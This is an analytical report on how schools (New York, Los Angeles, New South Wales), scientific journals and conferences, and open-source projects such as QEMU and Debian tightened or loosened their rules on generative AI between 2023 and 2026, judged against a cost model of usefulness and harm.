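On 24 March 2026 the city published its first general guidance, under a new chancellor, Kamar Samuels. The guidance sorted uses of AI by colour (Gould, 2026, *NYC schools get AI guidance using 'red light, green light' model*). Red uses, which were forbidden, included deciding grades, promotion and discipline, counselling pupils, and writing special education plans. Green uses included translation, lesson planning and some letters to families. Pupils' use of AI for research, exploration and creative projects was yellow, which meant caution. Most of the detail concerned teachers, although parents were worried about pupils' use.

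Samuels argued at the time that young people were already using AI and that fear should not leave schools "paralyzed". The city then gave the public 45 days to comment. It received more than 6,000 comments, 48% of them from educators and 42% from parents, and a petition for a two-year moratorium passed 3,000 signatures. Chalkbeat's *NYC Chancellor Kamar Samuels pledges stronger AI guardrails* (2026) reports that Samuels conceded in late May that "we missed the mark". He said he had expected fear of the technology but had found anger and distrust of institutions and software companies. In June, 29 of the 51 members of the City Council asked for an immediate pause, according to ArcaMax. In July, Samuels asked principals to stop buying educational software until the final rules were ready.

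### The moratorium of September 2026

Those rules came on 2 September, eight days before term. For the 2026–27 school year, pupils from 2-K (preschool for two-year-olds) through eighth grade (roughly age 13) may not use generative AI in school. The ban covers nearly 600,000 children, about two-thirds of the system's pupils, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). Companion chatbots, which offer emotional support or company, are banned in every grade. Pupils with disabilities keep the assistive technology in their support plans, and there are exceptions for pupils learning English.

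The city also said it would switch off the AI features of 38 programs it had previously allowed, or drop any program whose AI could not be switched off. It did not publish the list. An adviser to the mayor named the reading tutor Amira and products from the publisher HMH, but HMH replied that its elementary reading curriculum had no AI for pupils to use, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained*.

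The limits are looser in high schools. Every pupil there takes two 45-minute lessons a year on how AI works and where it goes wrong. Pupils on career courses may use AI tools under a teacher's supervision when the course requires it. Up to 50,000 others, about 17% of high school pupils, may join one of five pilots, each built around an approved product. One product, Quill, supports close reading for 15 minutes a week, and another, Edia, coaches pupils in mathematics for 20 minutes a week. Mayor Zohran Mamdani said that none of the five was a chatbot, but *NYC students face AI ban in new school year* (Gould, 2026) reports that some include chatbots.

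Schools must largely enforce the policy themselves. When asked how they would do this, Mamdani said the city trusted its teachers, principals and superintendents to comply. Michael Mulgrew, the head of the teachers' union, objected that this left individual teachers to work out which software broke the rules. The policy also includes little guidance on AI use at home, where teachers say cheating is widespread but hard to prove.

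The moratorium lasts one year unless the city renews it. The Technology in Schools Coalition, a panel of pupils, parents, teachers, officials and outside experts, must deliver recommendations in April 2027, according to New York City Public Schools.

### Los Angeles and New South Wales

Los Angeles blocked ChatGPT in December 2022, but by August 2023 its superintendent was considering a more permissive policy (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). In March 2024 the district launched an AI platform, Ed, which later failed (Blume, 2026, *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*). The district's rules eventually allowed pupils aged 13 and over to use AI under supervision after a lesson in "digital citizenship".

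On the day of New York's announcement, Los Angeles officials revealed that they had blocked generative AI on district laptops and tablets for their roughly 378,000 pupils, including those in high school. Members of the district's board had not known about the block. *LAUSD students barred from AI use in a surprise to school board* (Dale, 2026) describes how parents who had come to demand a moratorium rewrote their speeches at the podium to say thank you. Pupils can still use AI on a personal device if they do not sign in with their district account. A board committee will recommend a longer-term policy by the end of the school year, and its chair, Kelly Gonez, said she did not expect the pause to last forever.

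Early in 2023 several Australian states, including New South Wales, Queensland and Victoria, blocked ChatGPT in public schools, while South Australia left it open. That October the country's education ministers agreed on a national framework that let schools use generative AI from 2024. New South Wales built its own chatbot, NSWEduChat, and first tried it in 16 schools. It was designed to stay within school subjects and to answer pupils with guiding questions instead of a finished essay. This is closer to justified revision than New York's 2023 reversal, because the state changed the tool to address the worry about learning. The design is not evidence that pupils learn more with the chatbot, and they can still use a different one at home.

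### When usefulness is the harm

Schools set essays on *Macbeth* to teach pupils to read closely and to argue, not because they need the essays. A pupil who has a chatbot write the essay saves time but misses that practice. An accounting firm's client, by contrast, wants correct figures and does not mind how little effort they took.

Better AI therefore weakens one of the two reasons of January 2023 and strengthens the other. Suppose a chatbot gets every third algebra problem wrong. A pupil who relies on it has to do some algebra to check the answers. Once the chatbot gets every problem right and shows the steps, the pupil can hand in perfect homework without doing any algebra. Teachers also lose the invented quotations and odd errors that used to give copied work away. In the cost model, part of the harm *H* rises with the usefulness *U*.

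In 2026 New York's leaders relied much more on this second reason. Chancellor Samuels called the "productive struggle" of getting a problem wrong and trying again an essential part of learning that no chatbot could do for a child. The city's policy page still warns of inaccurate and biased output, but his objection would apply even to a perfectly accurate chatbot.

Correct answers can also mislead adults. Shael Polakow-Suransky, a former deputy chancellor who now runs a college of education, described a Bronx class working on fractions and decimals with an AI tutor. Many pupils reached the right answer, but few showed that they understood the idea, and the teacher was too busy with technical problems to spend much time with any of them. This was one visit to one classroom, but it suggests why a school that judged AI by the answers on the screen might think the lesson had gone well.

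The argument applies only when the AI does what the lesson is meant to teach. A pupil new to English who reads a translated science worksheet still has to do the science, and a program that asks a pupil to explain a step may add practice. New York's exceptions and its choice of pilots roughly follow this distinction, but its ban through eighth grade does not, because it also removes tools meant for practice. The city justifies removing those tools with a separate claim, that young children need teachers and classmates more than software.

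New York's return to restriction is therefore weaker evidence against the cost model than it looks, since the harm probably grew along with the usefulness, although nobody measured either. The department also stood to lose little by restricting pupils, because a school gains nothing when they save an evening's work. It does benefit considerably from the hours teachers save, and Samuels said the guidance for teachers had not changed since March. They may still use AI to plan lessons and draft messages, but not to grade. Convenience pressure would produce this difference in treatment. A more innocent explanation is also possible, because a teacher who drafts a lesson plan with AI has not skipped any learning.

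### Why the rule tightened in 2026

The parents' campaign best explains the timing in New York. The same chancellor, under the same mayor, issued permissive guidance in March and a moratorium in September. The comments, the petition and the council's letter came between the two. Hidalgo (2026) writes in *NYC's DOE AI Ban?*, an analysis by a civic technology group, that "Parents forced this." In the cost model, the campaign raised *f*, the share of the harm that falls on the organisation, because officials now faced political consequences for harm to pupils that they had not faced in 2023. The campaign did not win the two-year moratorium it had asked for, or the inclusion of high schools.

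The change of mayor explains less of the return to restriction, because Mamdani and Samuels had both taken office by January 2026, before the March guidance appeared. In April, protesters were still asking the mayor to break with his chancellor, according to Bamberger in *NYC parents tell Mayor Mamdani*. Mamdani's suspicion of technology companies may have made him easier to persuade. He said repeatedly that the companies existed to make a profit, while schools were there for their pupils.

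The wider reaction against screens matters more in Los Angeles. Its school board voted unanimously in April 2026 to require limits on classroom screen time, months before the block on AI (Langreo and Prothero, 2026, *Nation's 2nd Largest District Moves to Limit Student Screen Use*). New York announced its moratorium together with screen limits, and the state had already banned phones in schools. More than a dozen states considered laws on classroom devices and digital tools in their latest sessions, and seven, including states led by each party, passed them (Klein, 2026, *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*). If the reaction against screens is the main cause, the restrictions could last however much AI improves, or fade for reasons unrelated to AI.

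New evidence on learning seems to have contributed least to the return to restriction. Kelly Clancy, who founded the group Parents for AI Caution in Educational Spaces, cited a Brookings Institution study arguing that AI's risks in education currently outweigh its benefits, but she did so in March, when the city published the permissive version. In September Mamdani mainly cited a lack of evidence, saying he had yet to see a study showing that AI helped children in elementary and middle school, apart from research sponsored by companies that would profit. Putting the burden of proof on the people selling the tools is a reasonable choice for young children, but the city made the opposite choice in 2023 on evidence that was no better.

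### The case for access

Jean-Claude Brizard, who leads the education nonprofit Digital Promise, called the moratorium a "knee-jerk reaction", much the same words Banks had used about the first ban. He objects mainly that it is unfair, because children of better-off parents will learn to use AI at home and poor children will not. Richard Buery, a former deputy mayor, says that teachers already use AI tools to give pupils faster feedback and to make lessons that parents can use at home, and that a blanket ban through middle school would lose these benefits. Samuels himself had made a similar case in March, citing pupils behind in reading who need targeted help and English learners who need texts at their own level.

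These critics can also argue that the ban removes AI from the classroom, where a teacher can watch how a child uses it, but not from the phone at home, where pupils do their homework. If the danger is that chatbots do pupils' thinking for them, much of that happens where the ban doesn't apply. Supporters can reply that the ban was also about six-year-olds talking to a reading program in class, which it does prevent. One council member said he had received dozens of complaints about this.

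Brizard's argument about fairness depends on whether early access helps. If unsupervised use at home mostly replaces practice, the children with the most access may end up worse off. Studies could settle this better than principle can, but New York's moratorium year is not set up to produce strong ones. The moratorium began in every elementary and middle school at once, so the city has no similar classrooms of its own that kept the tools and could serve as a comparison. High schools apply to join the pilots, so keen schools will be over-represented, and the district describes its plan for evaluating the pilots as "limited". The coalition must also report in April, before the school year ends.

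## Scientific journals and peer review: from prohibition to disclosure

Unlike pupils, who write essays for practice, scientists write papers so that other people can use the results. Journals therefore have less reason than schools to care who or what drafted a paragraph, as long as the paper is correct and someone takes responsibility for it. Most publishers took roughly this view from the start, but the editors of the *Science* journals took ten months to adopt it.

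### *Science* and *Nature*

In January 2023 Holden Thorp, the editor-in-chief of *Science*, banned text, figures and images made by ChatGPT or any other AI tool. *ChatGPT is fun, but not an author* (2023) announced the rule and classed violations as scientific misconduct "no different from altered images or plagiarism of existing works". The ban did not cover data that researchers had deliberately generated with AI for a study, according to The Independent's *Scientific journals ban ChatGPT use by researchers to author studies*.

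Purdy, in *Journal and Publisher AI Policy Statements*, compared publishers' rules and found that only *Science* had forbidden AI-written text. Its stated reason was that authors must produce "original" work, which chatbots do not; errors were not the main reason. The editors also thought it "prudent to wait" until they knew which uses scientists would accept.

In the same month, *Nature* and the other Springer Nature journals, nearly 3,000 in all, chose to allow AI use if authors disclosed it. NISO's *Springer-Nature Sets Policy on Using ChatGPT* (2023) reproduces the policy's two principles: no language model could be an author, and researchers who used one had to document this in the methods section, the acknowledgements or another suitable place.

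On 16 November 2023 *Science* moved to disclosure as well. Authors could now use AI to write text if they said so in the cover letter and the acknowledgements and gave the tool, its version and the full prompt. They remained accountable for accuracy, plagiarism and citations, and AI-generated images still needed an editor's permission. Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers* (2023) quotes Thorp and the executive editor, Valda Vinson, who explained the decision by pointing to changes at several bodies that advise journal editors, including the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), and did not claim that chatbots had become more accurate or more original.

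The rule has since loosened further. *Science*'s current guidelines, quoted in a guide that the MIT Communication Lab (2023) updated in November 2026, don't require authors to declare AI tools that only correct or polish their language. The publisher Sage has a similar exemption, while Elsevier and the *Nature* journals want authors to disclose editing tools too. A scientist can now have a chatbot polish every paragraph of a paper for *Science* without disclosing it, which in early 2023 would have risked a finding of misconduct.

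### Why an AI still cannot be an author

At least four articles had credited ChatGPT as a co-author by January 2023, according to *ChatGPT listed as author on research papers* (2023). Publishers agreed almost at once that this was unacceptable, and still do. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, from the medical editors' group ICMJE, now describes AI use as "ubiquitous" but still tells authors not to list an AI as an author.

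Publishers say a program cannot be an author because it cannot answer questions about the work, correct it or take the blame if it is fraudulent. Greater capability does not obviously change this. In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Pennock (2026) argues that even agents that can carry out research independently do not qualify as authors, because nobody can hold them morally responsible for what they contribute. Pennock concludes that the scientists who use them must oversee them, disclose what the agents did and answer for the result.

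But the rule has also survived because authors give up almost nothing by following it. A researcher can have an AI draft the whole paper and then leave the AI off the list of authors, which most researchers would want to do anyway, since a co-author shares the credit. In the cost model, the usefulness forgone (*U*) is close to zero. The rule is also easy to enforce, because editors can see the names at the top of the paper.

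The reason for the rule still holds, and researchers lose very little by leaving an AI off the author list, so it is unclear from the record which of the two kept the rule in place. A harder test would come if leaving out the AI began to put researchers at a disadvantage, for instance if funders rewarded teams for crediting their AI systems. Stanford's Open Conference of AI Agents for Science is already one small exception to the consensus, since it requires authors to list an AI first, as an experiment.

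### What authors did under the rules

The largest study of these policies is by He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*. They took 5,114 journals from the most-cited quarter of their fields and collected each one's rules for authors in January 2025. Two language models sorted the rules into types, and people settled the disagreements. About 70% of the journals had a policy:

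| Policy in January 2025 | Journals |
| --- | --- |
| Authors may use AI but must disclose it | 3,556 |
| No policy found | 1,529 |
| Authors may not use AI | 27 |
| Authors may use AI without disclosing it | 2 |

By October, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure, and bans remained very rare.

He and Bu then estimated how much AI-written text appeared in the abstracts of 5.2 million papers from January 2021 to June 2025. The amount rose steeply from 2023, about as fast in journals with a policy as in those without one. Growth was fastest in the physical sciences, in journals that make most of their papers free to read, and among authors in countries where English is not the main language.

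Few authors disclosed their use of AI. He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that only 76, about 0.1%, declared help from AI with the writing. The disclosure rate rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025, but the estimated share of AI text in that last quarter was about 40 times as high, or roughly 17%. An earlier estimate that He and Bu cite from *Nature* found signs of AI text in about 14% of biomedical abstracts from 2024. Both figures predate the models of 2026, so the share today is probably higher.

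The study's title overstates its findings, however. Nearly all the policies allowed AI, so there is no reason to expect them to have curbed its use. Only 27 journals in the sample banned AI, too few to show whether bans work. He and Bu also did not know when each journal adopted its policy, and some policies may have come too late to affect the papers in the sample.

The gap in disclosure is more informative, though the 40-to-one ratio overstates how many authors broke a rule. Some authors probably used AI only to polish their text, which several publishers exempt from disclosure. The count also covers only statements in the methods and acknowledgements, so it misses authors who told the editor in a cover letter. Even so, two-thirds of the papers that disclosed AI use were in journals with a policy, which is about the share we would expect if policies had no effect on disclosure and papers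 were spread evenly across the journals.

In a survey behind Oxford University Press's *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence* (2026), 74% of researchers were unclear about when to disclose AI use. Some authors may also fear that editors and reviewers will think less of a paper if they know a chatbot helped. An author who stays silent avoids that risk and is very unlikely to get caught.

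### How to detect AI text in bulk

He and Bu's main method relies on language models having favourite words. Suppose a certain adjective appears in 1% of abstracts that people wrote and in 11% of those that an AI wrote. If it appears in 3% of this month's abstracts, the month's output looks like a mixture. With *h* for the human rate, *a* for the AI rate and *p* for the observed rate, the share of AI text α satisfies

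*p* = (1 − α)*h* + α*a*,

so that α = (*p* − *h*)/(*a* − *h*), or 20% here. The real method does this for all adjectives at once and picks the α under which the observed pattern is most likely.

The result depends on *h* and *a* not having changed since they were measured. People who read a lot of AI text may start to use the words that are common in it. If that raised *h* to 2% in the example, the true share would be only 11%, and the method's estimate would be nearly double that. The method can also underestimate the share, because newer models use different words and careful users delete the telltale ones. If *a* fell to 6%, the true share would be 40%. He and Bu add that formulaic technical prose and the English of non-native speakers can resemble AI text, and that the method cannot distinguish text that AI polished from text that it wrote.

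They checked their estimates in three other ways. The first counted 110 words typical of AI, and the second measured how far word frequencies had risen above the trend of 2021 and 2022. Both agreed closely with the main method (correlations of 0.94 and 0.98), but they also count words, as the main method does, so they could share its mistakes. The third check used the commercial detector ZeroGPT on 30 abstracts a month and agreed less well (0.66).

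An editor cannot use this evidence to prove that a particular author used AI. Before ChatGPT, the average paper already contained about 15 of the words typical of AI text, and by 2025 it contained more than 30. That is a large change across millions of papers, but an individual paper with 30 may just have a wordy author.

### Peer review and confidentiality

Before a journal publishes a paper or an agency funds a project, other scientists read it in confidence and write a critique. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's medical research, banned reviewers from using generative AI for this in June 2023. The tools were already popular. *Science funding agencies say no to using AI for peer review* (Kaiser, 2023) describes a conference that April where one scientist called ChatGPT indispensable for drafting NIH critiques, and others nodded. Greg Siegle, a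 neuroscientist who overheard them, found it "very scary" and wrote to complain.

NIH's *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited* (2023) required every reviewer to sign an agreement not to paste applications into online AI tools, with possible exceptions for people who need assistive technology. The agency's reason was that reviewers cannot know who will store or read what they paste. *Science* gave the same reason in November 2023 when it barred its reviewers from using AI, on the same day it began allowing authors to use it.

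Improving an AI model doesn't reduce the risk of leaking confidential text, but changing how the text is handled can. A model that runs on the reviewer's own computer sends nothing to anyone, yet NIH's wording forbids that too, so its rule is broader than the concern behind it requires. The National Science Foundation (NSF), another US funder, wrote a narrower rule. NSF's *Notice to Research Community* bars reviewers from uploading proposals to "non-approved" tools, which leaves room for the agency to approve one.

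Computer science conferences, where researchers publish much of their work on AI, now differ widely on the use of AI in peer review. WG, a workshop on graph theory, still forbids reviewers for its 2027 meeting to upload papers to generative AI. The organisers of CHI, the main conference on how people use computers, are trying out several AI tools in their 2027 review process, with people still responsible for the reviews (Cox, Tang and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Tools in the CHI 2027 Papers Review Process*).

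The pressure comes from the growing number of papers. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, received about 12,000 submissions for 2025, 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027. Organisers have responded partly with numerical limits. CVPR, a computer-vision conference, allows each author 25 papers and rejects any more without reading them. From 2027, each author may also submit only one paper that has no author qualified to review for the conference. Software can check both rules, but it can't reliably detect when a reviewer has secretly asked a chatbot for an opinion.

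### The rules for STOC 2027

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has gone furthest in rebuilding its process around AI. In *Explaining the New Policies*, its 99-member programme committee warns that people can now generate papers on important open problems without understanding the problems or the field. Such authors could not answer basic questions at the conference, and a large number of their papers would leave the committee no time for proper discussion.

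Authors and reviewers may use AI, but the committee expects them to disclose it, except when authors use it for minor copy-editing. The organisers publish every submission so that reviewers can give papers to a language model without revealing anything secret. STOC also asks for the authors' consent. A year earlier, the organisers had tested AI only on the authors' side, with a Google-based tool that looked for mistakes before submission. STOC's *Automated Pre-Submission Feedback* describes the tool.

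In return, the committee added other restrictions. Nobody may be an author on more than five papers, and authors are no longer anonymous, partly because they should be willing to stand behind their work. Each paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author appears on screen and explains the result. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the organisers treat a paper without a video as withdrawn, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever its technical merits.

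The video tests understanding, so nobody has to work out who wrote the text. However, an author could rehearse a script from a chatbot, and nobody is there to ask follow-up questions. The video also penalises good mathematicians who speak badly. Naming authors brings back an older problem, that reviewers may go easier on famous people.

Submissions rose despite the cap. The two previous STOC conferences had about 800 each, and the committee expected between 1,200 and 1,600 for 2027, or many more without new rules. STOC's public list shows 1,665, about double the earlier figure. Submissions to two other theory conferences, SODA and ITCS, rose by 50% and 66% for 2027. STOC's larger increase doesn't prove that its rules had no effect, because the other two conferences had counted their papers before STOC's deadline, in a year when AI was improving quickly. Without the cap and the video, STOC's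 number might have been higher still.

### Venues that kept or tightened their limits

In October 2026 the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* adopted a cautious AI policy. Its editors think being too restrictive is less risky than being too permissive, and they expect to revise the rules as AI and opinion change. The policy forbids referees to use AI for their reports or to show a manuscript to any AI, including the detection tool Pangram (BJPS 2026). It also describes philosophy as something done "by persons, for persons" to cultivate understanding. This is close to the argument about learning in schools, and it would still apply if AI became more accurate.

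*多家期刊发布AI使用规范* ("Several journals publish rules on AI use"; Yue, 2026) describes rules that several Chinese journals issued that summer. *Consumer Economics* lets authors use AI to search the literature and polish their language, but not to lead the writing of the core argument, analysis or conclusions. *Vocational and Technical Education* rejects papers written entirely or mostly by AI. These editors accept the uses that *Science* no longer asks about and try to limit AI's role in developing the ideas, which is even harder for them to detect.

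Some reviewers have set their own limit. Those who sign the *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability* decline to review papers whose prose seems predominantly AI-generated, because they can no longer assume that the authors chose and would defend each claim. They admit that prose is imperfect evidence, but deciding how to spend their own unpaid time requires much less proof than a finding of misconduct.

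### Justified revision or an unenforceable rule

STOC's decision to let reviewers use AI is the clearest example here of a justified policy change. Confidentiality was the reason to keep AI out of reviewing, and the committee stopped keeping submissions confidential before it lifted the restriction. NIH could not do the same, because applicants would not want rivals to read their plans before the work had begun. Confidentiality therefore still justifies NIH's ban, even if reviewers have a strong motive to break it and little chance of getting caught.

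The reversal at *Science* was only partly justified. Thorp and Vinson had said they were waiting to learn what scientists would accept, and by November 2023 the main editors' bodies had answered that question. But the claim that a chatbot's text is not original went unanswered. The ban was also nearly unenforceable, since editors could catch only authors who confessed or were careless. Thorp and Vinson did not mention this, but it must have made the ban easier to give up.

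FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, later made a similar change. For 2026 it banned AI-generated text and allowed only disclosed help with grammar, formatting and fluency. For 2027 authors may generate content with AI if they disclose it and take full responsibility for it. *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026) presents this as a move towards the policy of the conference's parent society, the ACM. Matching the ACM's policy makes the rules simpler for authors, but it is not evidence that the original worry has gone.

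Disclosure rules have much the same weakness as the bans they replaced, because editors cannot check whether authors comply. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, wants journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences to require detailed statements, and opens with one listing what GPT-5.6 Sol did for the essay. Scientists who care about the norm will disclose their AI use too, but for everyone else the rule is voluntary. *Science* exempts polishing, the use that was hardest to check.

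Editors can hold authors responsible for a paper's content much more easily than they can enforce rules on AI use. If a paper cites a study that does not exist, they can reject or retract the paper without proving that a chatbot invented the reference.

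## Open-source software projects: bans, exceptions and votes in public

Open-source projects publish their code for anyone to use and change, and many debate their rules on public mailing lists, so anyone can read why people wanted a ban, who objected, and what the project said when it lifted the ban. Schools and journals rarely leave such a record. Outsiders propose changes, known as patches or pull requests, and a small group of maintainers, many of them volunteers, decides which to accept. The maintainers usually write the rules on AI too.

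### QEMU's ban and its exceptions

In June 2025 the developers of the QEMU emulator agreed to decline any contribution that they knew or suspected to contain AI-generated content. Everyone who contributes to QEMU signs the Developer's Certificate of Origin, a statement that they have the right to submit the code under its licence. Language models are trained on code under many different licences, some of them incompatible with QEMU's, and the law on who owns their output was unsettled. Daniel Berrangé explained in *docs*, the patch that introduced the ban, that contributors therefore could not credibly sign the certificate for AI-generated code. He added that the companies selling AI tools had a conflict of interest when they said there was no legal problem.

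Developers could still use AI for research, debugging and finding bugs, as long as they kept its output out of their patches. Berrangé expected the ban to end as the legal questions were resolved and the tools matured, so he thought it was best to "start strict and safe, then relax".

Within days, Michael Tsirkin, who had been away during the drafting, made the first request to relax the ban. He wanted an exemption for routine restructuring, such as updating all the code that uses a function when the function's inputs change. He thought this work contained nothing for copyright to protect. Kevin Wolf replied that ordinary software had long done such jobs reliably. Stefan Hajnoczi answered that describing the change to an AI in plain language was easier than writing the search patterns that the older tools need.

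The original policy granted an exception only if the contributor could show that the copyright status of the tool's output was clear. In September 2025, Bonzini (2025) proposed in *docs/code-provenance* that contributors instead explain what they wanted to use AI for and agree with the project on why they could credibly sign the certificate. When the change went in, Bonzini wrote that granting an exception did not "solve the AI copyright problem" but meant accepting a position that a reasonable contributor could hold. This already loosened the policy, since contributors now needed a plausible argument rather than legal clarity.

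Three days after proposing the new process, Bonzini suggested an exception for much the same chores Tsirkin had named. But a copy of QEMU's *Code provenance* from 25 August 2026 still contained the ban and listed no exceptions.

### The proposal of May 2026

On 25 May 2026, Tsirkin (2026) tried again in *code-provenance*, proposing a list of exceptions as a first step towards "moving with the times". One exception would have allowed AI-written code whenever its creative part was clearly specific to QEMU. Peter Maydell, another QEMU developer, thought this was too broad and asked for a discussion before anyone changed the text.

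Four days later Bonzini (2026) posted a fuller proposal in *docs/devel*, based largely on a message by Wolf. It would allow AI for tests, documentation, mechanical changes and bug fixes of up to 20 lines. Anything larger would need a maintainer's agreement in advance. Contributors would add a line beginning "AI-used-for:" to say what the AI had done, but would not have to name the model or supply their prompts.

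Paolo Bonzini wrote that a complete ban had been easy to maintain while AI output was "rarely usable", but had become harder to justify as the tools improved. In the cost model, the usefulness forgone under a ban (*U*) had grown. He wrote that the legal concern had not changed, because nobody had settled what happens if a model accidentally reproduces someone's copyrighted code.

According to Bonzini, the balance of risk had shifted. Projects that accepted AI-assisted code had not run into serious legal trouble, and organisations such as the software company Red Hat had judged the risk acceptable. He conceded that a community of individual developers lacks a company's legal backing, and that even an unfounded dispute would be a long distraction.

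The absence of lawsuits is only weak evidence that the risk is low, because copied code can go unnoticed for years and copyright cases are slow. Vaughan found that NASA's engineers drew too much comfort from a run of safe flights, and QEMU's developers could make a similar mistake. Bonzini relied partly on the absence of lawsuits, but he also limited AI to places where a mistake would be easy to undo.

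### Allowing what is easy to remove

The proposal sorts patches by how hard they would be to remove. Suppose one AI-written patch in 1,000 contains copied code. If the patch is a test that takes an hour to delete, accepting it adds under four seconds of work on average. If it changes core code, and other developers build on it for three years before anyone notices, replacing it might take 400 hours. The average is then 24 minutes, even though the chance of copying is the same. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a project can relax a rule without knowing how often models copy.

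Even after deleting a patch, QEMU could still be liable for the versions people have already downloaded. Reviewers do not save time either, because somebody still has to read a test even if it would be easy to remove. Bonzini argued that the limits would also keep the volume of review manageable, which is plausible for a 20-line fix but less so for documentation.

Maydell agreed with most of this but objected to letting individual maintainers approve larger AI-written changes. He argued that a maintainer could reasonably take on the reviewing if that were the only concern, but that the project should apply the same rule everywhere if it wants to limit the damage from code it might have to remove. In terms of the cost model, the maintainer who grants the exception gets the useful patch, while the whole project shares the legal risk.

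Tsirkin replied that a maintainer could tell when code was so specific to QEMU that accidental copying was almost impossible. Bonzini gave the example of repetitive code that follows closely from a human-written design. Both replies concern how likely copying is, so they do not fully answer Maydell's point about who should decide, given that the whole project bears the consequences.

Maydell also had doubts about AI-written documentation, even though documentation is easy to delete. AI-written code must at least compile and pass tests, but only human readers can catch a false sentence in a manual. Documentation should also record what the developers intended, and an AI working from the code can only describe what the code does. Tsirkin valued AI for helping non-native speakers with their English. Maydell did not object to using AI to check grammar or translate, only to having it draft the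 text from scratch.

### What QEMU adopted

QEMU replaced its complete ban on AI-generated code in December 2026, according to OpenNET's *Проект QEMU разрешил ограниченный приём изменений, созданных при помощи AI* (2026) ("QEMU allows limited acceptance of changes created with AI"). Contributors may now submit such code under certain conditions if they mark it and take responsibility for it. The developers had not agreed on large changes, so they put off that decision.

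Under the new rules, only a person may write to maintainers, file a bug report or send a pull request. AI may correct the grammar of what a person wrote but may not write the text itself. QEMU had still allowed AI-written bug reports in September, so it tightened this rule while loosening another.

This is a mixed case under the test for erosion. Limiting AI to smaller changes does guard against the legal risk, so that part of the new policy is close to justified revision. But the developers could have adopted the same safeguard in June 2025, when Tsirkin asked for something similar. Between then and the policy change, the law became only a little clearer, while the tools improved much more. According to OpenNET, the new rules mention this improvement in connection with small pieces of code.

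### Debian's vote

Debian is a version of the Linux operating system built by volunteers, who settle major disputes by vote. In August 2026 they voted on whether to restrict AI in their own work, such as packaging software and writing documentation. The vote did not cover the thousands of outside programs that Debian distributes.

Each voter ranked eight proposals and "none of the above". Debian compares the options two at a time, and an option that beats every other one wins. Option 5, "Responsible Use of Generative AI", won. It neither endorses nor prohibits the tools. The figures below come from Debian's *General Resolution* (2026). The totals differ between pairs because voters could rank two options equally.

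| Option | Preferred option 5 | Preferred this option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Ban AI-assisted contributions in Debian's founding principles | 287 | 115 |
| 2. Allow AI on conditions, including disclosure | 203 | 148 |
| 3. Reject AI as far as practical | 272 | 127 |
| 4. Accept AI, with contributors responsible and AI work marked | 232 | 115 |
| 6. Encourage people to avoid AI, but leave it to them | 210 | 130 |
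| 7. Ban AI output, but allow AI as a research aid | 251 | 139 |
| 8. Discourage AI because of climate damage | 244 | 154 |
| None of the above | 281 | 126 |

Supporters of the full ban cited unclear copyright, inaccurate output and the ethics of AI companies, whose data-collecting programs had knocked some of Debian's servers offline. They also argued that newcomers who depend on AI would not learn enough to replace experienced developers. They admitted that a ban could be hard to enforce but trusted the community to follow it in good faith. Option 4 called a ban counterproductive and unenforceable.

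The ban needed three votes in favour for every one against, because it would have amended Debian's founding Social Contract. It would also have failed under a simple majority, since it lost to "none of the above" by 257 votes to 144. Many developers would still have accepted strict limits. Option 7, the narrower ban, beat "none of the above" by 213 to 192 but lost heavily to more permissive proposals. Fewer than half of Debian's developers voted (425 of 1,045).

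Under the winning text, developers must understand and check what they submit and keep confidential material out of outside AI services. They should also seek agreement before making large automated changes. Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* notes that although Debian requires a clear licence for everything it distributes, the resolution takes no position on the copyright status of AI output, so each contributor has to judge it.

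Debian's developers voted not to create a restriction, rather than to loosen an existing one. The vote still shows convenience pressure, because the winning text includes the argument that AI lets volunteers spend more of their limited time on work that needs expertise. Many Debian developers maintain their own packages, so those who benefit from AI are often also the ones who have to repair the result when they use it carelessly.

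### Cheap to write, expensive to check

In many other projects, one person saves time by using AI and somebody else has to check the result. Bonzini's proposal mentions this problem too. With AI, a patch takes less work to write but just as much to understand, and reviewers can no longer assume that the author has thought about every line.

Better AI can improve the quality of patches without reducing the number that reviewers have to read. Suppose a project's reviewers have five hours a week. They receive ten patches, spend half an hour on each and accept five, so each accepted patch takes an hour of review. Then AI makes patches easier to write, and 40 arrive, of which only four are good. Reading them all would take 20 hours, or five hours for each accepted patch. If the AI improves until all 40 are good, each accepted patch takes only half an hour, but the reviewers still need 20 hours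 to read all 40 and have only five.

Better AI can also make bad submissions harder to recognise. Bennée (2026) reports in *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age* that QEMU's bug reports began to rise sharply around March 2026, when models became much better at finding security flaws. One person filed 120 seemingly valid reports within a few minutes. Earlier AI reports had been easier to dismiss. As reports became more plausible, the developers feared missing a real flaw and had to debate how much effort to spend on them.

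The reports also became more complete. Developers want a test case that reproduces the problem, and AI usually supplies one, but it also adds a lot of text. Alex Bennée describes a report of nearly 4,000 words whose main point is that QEMU can stop abruptly if someone feeds it corrupted data. It will probably take a specialist to decide whether this matters. Nearly half of the open confidential reports concern neglected parts of the code, and probably nobody will act on them.

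Godot Foundation's *Changes to our Contribution Policies* (2026) describes another problem with AI contributions. Reviewers for Godot, a free video game engine, give their time partly because their advice may train a future maintainer, and reviewing becomes demoralising when the advice goes to a machine instead. The foundation announced on 30 June 2026 that it would change its rules to reduce maintainers' workload while keeping a way for newcomers to learn. The concern about training maintainers resembles the argument about practice in schools, and it would remain even if AI became more capable.

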